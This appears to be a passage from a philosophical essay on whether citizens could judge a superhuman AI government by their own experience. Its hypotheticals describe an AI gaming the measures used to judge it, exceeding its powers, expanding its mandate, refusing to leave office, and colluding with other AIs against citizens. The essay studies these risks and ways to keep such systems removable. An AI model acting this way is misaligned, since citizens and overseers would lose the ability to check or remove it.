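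Another objection is that computers lack morality, so they should not make decisions that affect people's lives. Sætra replies that this would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance, and that a machine without morals can't be corrupted by power. Brake assistance is a poor comparison for a government, though, because a driver finds out at once whether the car has stopped.

Sætra argues that even if nobody could follow the AI's reasoning, people could judge it by observable results. Politicians already rely on economists whose methods they don't understand, though a politician who doubts one economist can at least ask another. The philosopher John Danaher had argued that a problem with present governments is no excuse for a worse version of it under algorithms. Sætra replies that AI government only has to improve on what exists. But citizens would need to be able to tell that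 it was an improvement.

The last objection is that nobody would clearly be responsible for the AI's decisions. Sætra proposes holding its makers legally liable, or creating a human council to set its goals and supervise it. He also requires a backup in case the system fails or people want to reduce its role. Many machine-learning models went wrong during the Covid-19 pandemic because their makers had trained them on normal behaviour, so humans must be able to step in.

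Sætra's citizens would rely on much more than their own experience. Somebody tested the box against human experts by measuring how well each met the same goals, which no citizen could do from daily life. The tests would go out of date, and after thirty years of government by the box there might be no human policies left to compare with its own. Even thirty years without a major error would be weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

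Sætra does not think a good record is enough. He says that if God had made the box, people should use it, but that a box made by humans needs close supervision because its makers have their own values and often want profit. Two boxes with the same record would therefore deserve different amounts of trust. He has since become more cautious about how people describe such systems. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that people who value democracy may need stronger arguments for it and should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI.

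The computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelović wants AI to help replace democracy. In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, he says the aim should be rule *for* the people, whether or not it is rule *by* them. He thinks most voters know too little history, economics and statistics to judge policy, and that better schooling could not fix this. He points out that nobody proposes a popular vote on whether to approve a drug. But regulators can approve drugs because trials compare patients who took them with patients who did not, and a government that rules everyone has no such trial. It would need some other way to find out whether its rule is for the people.

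### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's service conception of authority gives the most promising reason to accept a ruler whose decisions nobody can understand. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates it with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Even a member who doesn't know why has reason to obey if following the board's rules serves the member's interest in a well-run club better than acting on personal judgment would. Citizens governed by an AI could have the same kind of reason to obey it.

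Raz adds two conditions. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. An AI that chose better husbands and wives than people choose for themselves might still have no authority over whom they marry. People must also be able to know that the authority meets these conditions, since otherwise they would be right to obey it only by luck. On this view, an AI could serve its citizens perfectly and still lack authority over them because they had no reliable way to tell how well it served them. The own-experience test is an attempt to meet this second condition with little effort.

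Placani doubts that people can meet it. A person may have no common measure for weighing a better decision against the value of making the decision oneself. She also argues that someone who does better by obeying an authority has a reason to act as if it is legitimate, which is different from believing that it is. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the example of a very tall ladder, which a person may believe is stable but not rely on before checking, because so much depends on being right.

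Conversely, citizens could follow an AI's directions for a trial period without deciding that the AI was legitimate, as long as they could end the trial.

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff objects that an expert's orders are useful only if people can tell what the orders require more easily than they can weigh the reasons themselves. He also argues that in a society with many different outlooks, citizens often have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to obey different ones. An AI could make its orders very clear. If it knew more than any human about every subject, citizens would also have less reason to prefer different experts, though people who disagreed about whether to prolong life at any cost might still need advisers with different aims.

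### Rulers and ruled of similar ability

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. John Rawls required political power to rest on reasons that citizens could assess. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if they can effectively contest the power others have over them. Raz requires only that citizens can assess an authority's record, but Rost thinks even this assumes some similarity.

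Rost tests the assumption on an imaginary superhuman AI with a narrow job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Its mandate lapses unless humans renew it, human governments keep every other power, and the AI is at least trying to do its job. Governing a country would be much harder to supervise. The AI still fails four of Rost's six tests for reasons that come from the gap in ability:

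- Citizens could not understand its reasons well enough to endorse them.
- They would be subject to a power they could not effectively contest.
- Its job would tend to grow.
- Everything it did would fail together if it failed.

Better institutions might solve the last two problems, but Rost thinks the others need new political theory. The remaining tests, on accountability and on whether humans could correct the AI, depend more on future technology.

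One can object that Rost took the tests from democratic theory, so an AI that nobody understands was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks. This reply is only partly convincing, because humans can follow how those institutions reason. The imaginary AI fails Rawls's requirement almost by definition. The own-experience test was meant to avoid that requirement, so Rost's objections to Raz matter more here.

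Raz's test compares how people do under an authority with how they would have done without it. Rost accepts that this can work when the gap in ability is moderate. For example, politicians can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, and their own economists can help them judge its explanations. But a superhuman AI changes the conditions under which people make the comparison, as well as everything else.

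Suppose an AI's new medicines add five years to life expectancy in its own country, and a neighbouring country adds four by copying them. Comparing the two countries would put the AI's effect at one year. If the neighbour's life expectancy instead fell by two years because its doctors moved to the AI's country, the same comparison would put the effect at seven years, although the gain at home was five years in both cases.

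The AI could also predict which measures people would use to judge it and act on those measures directly, much as chatbots trained on approval learn to please. Rost's final difficulty is that only the AI may be able to tell whether the measures capture what people value. Citizens would then be unable to check the measures that an independent evaluation depends on.

### Does felt harm end the regress?

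The regress applies to most figures people use to judge governments. Income per person, for example, is useful only as a sign of other things people want, and someone has to check how good a sign it is. A ruler that tried hard to raise income per person could make it a worse sign without anyone else noticing.

Pain and hunger, by contrast, are bad in themselves on every major view of what makes a life go well, so nobody has to check whether they are reliable signs of something else.

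The harm people feel can also show that a measure is wrong. Suppose an AI reports that nobody waits more than a month for an operation, but a woman has been waiting for nine months, perhaps because the hospital took her off the list. She doesn't need to be as clever as the AI to know that the figure is false in her case, and if a thousand others say the same, the public can stop trusting it.

Experience ends Rost's regress only when it contradicts the figures. Even if everyone does get an operation within a month and nobody complains, waiting times may be a poor measure of medicine, because many of the operations may have been unnecessary.

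Even harm that people feel is a limited check on a government. It reveals a problem only after people have started to suffer, and it works only if someone listens to them. A ruler could also relieve a symptom without treating its cause, for example by calming people who had good reason to be frightened.

### "What makes you boss?"

Even a ruler with an excellent record needs some right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that whoever knows best is entitled to command. His *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) replies to the economist Bryan Caplan, who favoured giving economists more political power. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he thinks it is wrong to expect everyone to accept a particular group's rule when reasonable citizens could doubt that the group knows best.

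Estlund accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a good answer, but he says that "because I know best" isn't one. He requires an expert's claim to be acceptable to citizens generally, leaving aside the plainly unreasonable. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's condition comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

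Experience might help an AI meet Estlund's condition in some areas. If famine had ended under its rule and returned wherever people stopped following its advice, a reasonable person would find it hard to deny that it knew how to prevent famine. But reasonable people could still doubt its thirty-year plan for taxes.

If citizens could remove an AI, it could also answer Estlund's question by saying that it ruled because they allowed it to and could change their minds. Otherwise it could only answer "because I know best", however good its record.

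Citizens could also take an AI's advice without giving it power. McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011) discusses an example that the philosopher Stephen Darwall used against Raz. A financial expert may know so much that a client would do best to follow every instruction, yet the expert has no right to command the client. Raz replied to the example, and his *The Problem of Authority* also considers the criticism that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership of the same community. An AI could have the citizens' consent, but it is hard to see how it could be a fellow citizen.

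Rost recounts that in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, but only as advice when sentencing. But advice can turn into control in practice. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites a system in Poland that recommended how to allocate resources to increase employment. Clerks were supposed to review the recommendations, but they questioned fewer than 1% of them.

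### Whether people want results alone

Citizens might not care about free elections if a ruler made them rich and safe. In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) estimated how much people would have to gain before they would give up free elections. They surveyed people online in eight countries, about 2,000 in each except Argentina and Singapore, where the samples were smaller. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary societies that differed at random in the respondent's own income, the country's income, inequality, social mobility, safety, public health care and whether elections were free.

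People everywhere valued income and safety to a similar degree. Respondents were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to choose a society if their own income there was higher by an amount equal to the national average. How much they valued free elections varied much more. People in Argentina, Mexico and the United States were over 25 points more likely to choose a society with free elections, but the difference was at most 10 points in China and India, where the samples came from cities.

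According to the paper's summary, the average American would give up free elections for extra income equal to twice the US average, and the average Chinese respondent for a quarter of the Chinese average. In the introduction, the figures are roughly three times and a third of those averages. Relative to their country's average income, Americans asked for eight or nine times as much as Chinese respondents.

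| What mattered most to respondents | Countries |
|---|---|
| Free elections | Argentina, United States |
| Safety | Singapore |
| Own income, then free elections | Mexico, Philippines, South Africa |
| Own income, then safety | China, India |

Respondents knew each society's income, safety and health care when they chose, and many still preferred the one with elections. This makes it harder to say that people want elections only for the results, though some may have wanted them as insurance in case the good results stopped. The choices were imaginary, and none involved an AI. Chinese respondents have never voted out a government, so the low price they put on elections may partly reflect not knowing what they would be giving up.

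Extra money mattered less to people the more they had, so richer respondents wanted larger sums to give up elections. If this held under a superhuman government that still let people vote, those it had made rich would want the most money to give up their votes.

British people seem to like the results of AI administration but dislike the loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had people read about officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare claims or bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed the AI's efficiency raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. When the text stressed that nobody could assess the AI's decisions, challenge them or easily go back to human staff, both fell sharply.

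These were reactions to short descriptions of limited tasks, and people who had used a faster tax office might feel differently. Wuttke and his colleagues fear what they call "failure by success", in which early gains persuade a government to hand over more work, officials lose the skills to do it themselves, and the public discovers the harm when it is hard to reverse.

### An alarm that can dismiss a government

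The own-experience argument can survive most of these objections if its defenders stop claiming that contented citizens certify a good government. A revised version would go like this:

1. Some harms, such as hunger and untreated pain, are bad on any reasonable view of a good life, and the people who suffer them know it.
2. A capable government that cares about its people rarely lets such harms become widespread.
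3. Widespread harm of this kind is therefore a good reason to dismiss the government, even if nobody can refute its excuses.
4. The absence of such harm is not enough to show that the government is good.

In this version, citizens' experience can give them reason to reject the AI's rule, but it cannot show them that the rule is safe. Citizens don't have to know what a better ruler would have achieved or win an argument with the AI about causes. Rost's analysis partly supports this approach. In human institutions, people can punish a ruler whose reasons they don't understand, and Rost considers sanctions the most workable part of holding an AI accountable. But sanctions work only if the AI cannot evade them.

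The price of ignoring excuses is that citizens will sometimes dismiss a good ruler after bad luck. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that their ruler is bad. During one term in office, a bad ruler lets a serious harm happen with probability 0.6, and a good one suffers such a disaster with probability 0.1. After a disaster, the chance that the ruler is bad is

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%

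The ruler is still more likely to be good than bad. Whether to dismiss it depends on what is at stake. If citizens gain 10 points by dismissing a bad ruler and lose 5 by dismissing a good one, the average result is

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1

so they should dismiss it. Now suppose that they depend on the AI to run hospitals and power stations, and that managing without it costs another 4 points whether it was good or bad. The average result drops to −3, and sensible citizens keep a ruler that they think has a 40% chance of being bad.

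| Extra cost of managing without the AI | How sure citizens must be that the ruler is bad before dismissing it |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 33% |
| 4 points | 60% |
| 7 points | 80% |
| 10 points | 100% |

If dismissing the ruler meant an extra loss of 4 points, citizens would wait for a second disaster, which would raise the chance that the ruler is bad to 80%. If the loss were 10 points, they would gain nothing by dismissing even a ruler they knew was bad. They would put up with the harm even though they had noticed it and were right about its cause.

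Dependence on the AI would probably grow without anyone planning it. Rost describes how legislatures might hand over one task after another because the AI had done the last one well, with each step democratic and reasonable. In a crisis, the AI might act beyond its powers, and people would forgive it because it had saved them. It could also point out, correctly, that two areas of policy were connected and that it needed control of both. A good record would make the AI harder to remove if it later turned bad.

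For citizens' experience to work as an alarm, humans would have to keep practising the jobs they might need to take back. A hospital could, for example, run without the AI for a few weeks each year, though care would be worse in those weeks. Sætra requires a backup, but maintaining one would seem more wasteful as the AI improved. Several independent AIs would make it easier to replace any one of them, and Rost thinks any workable proposal would need them to check each other. Citizens could then dismiss one without returning to human government, though they could not easily tell whether the AIs were cooperating against them.

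People should also be able to remove the AI by means within their abilities, such as voting, rather than by outwitting its security. A fixed term is safer still, because the AI would lose power unless people renewed its term, and nobody would have to prove wrongdoing. Ancient Rome limited its dictators to six months. In 458 BC the dictator Cincinnatus ended a military emergency in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost points out that he lived in a society that expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. A superhuman AI might have no such reason to leave, so the limit would have to work even against its will. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that for a system much more capable than its overseers.

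The alarm also needs victims who can speak freely and statisticians whom the ruler does not control, because the voters who could dismiss the ruler may not feel the harm themselves, as with famine and the cuts to foreign aid.

Citizens' experience would give a more reliable warning if they limited what they handed over to the AI. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes. An AI that ran buses and processed tax returns would be fairly easy to judge and replace. One that decided which dangerous viruses laboratories could study might do far more good, because its foresight would be most valuable there, but citizens might not notice a mistake until it caused an epidemic.
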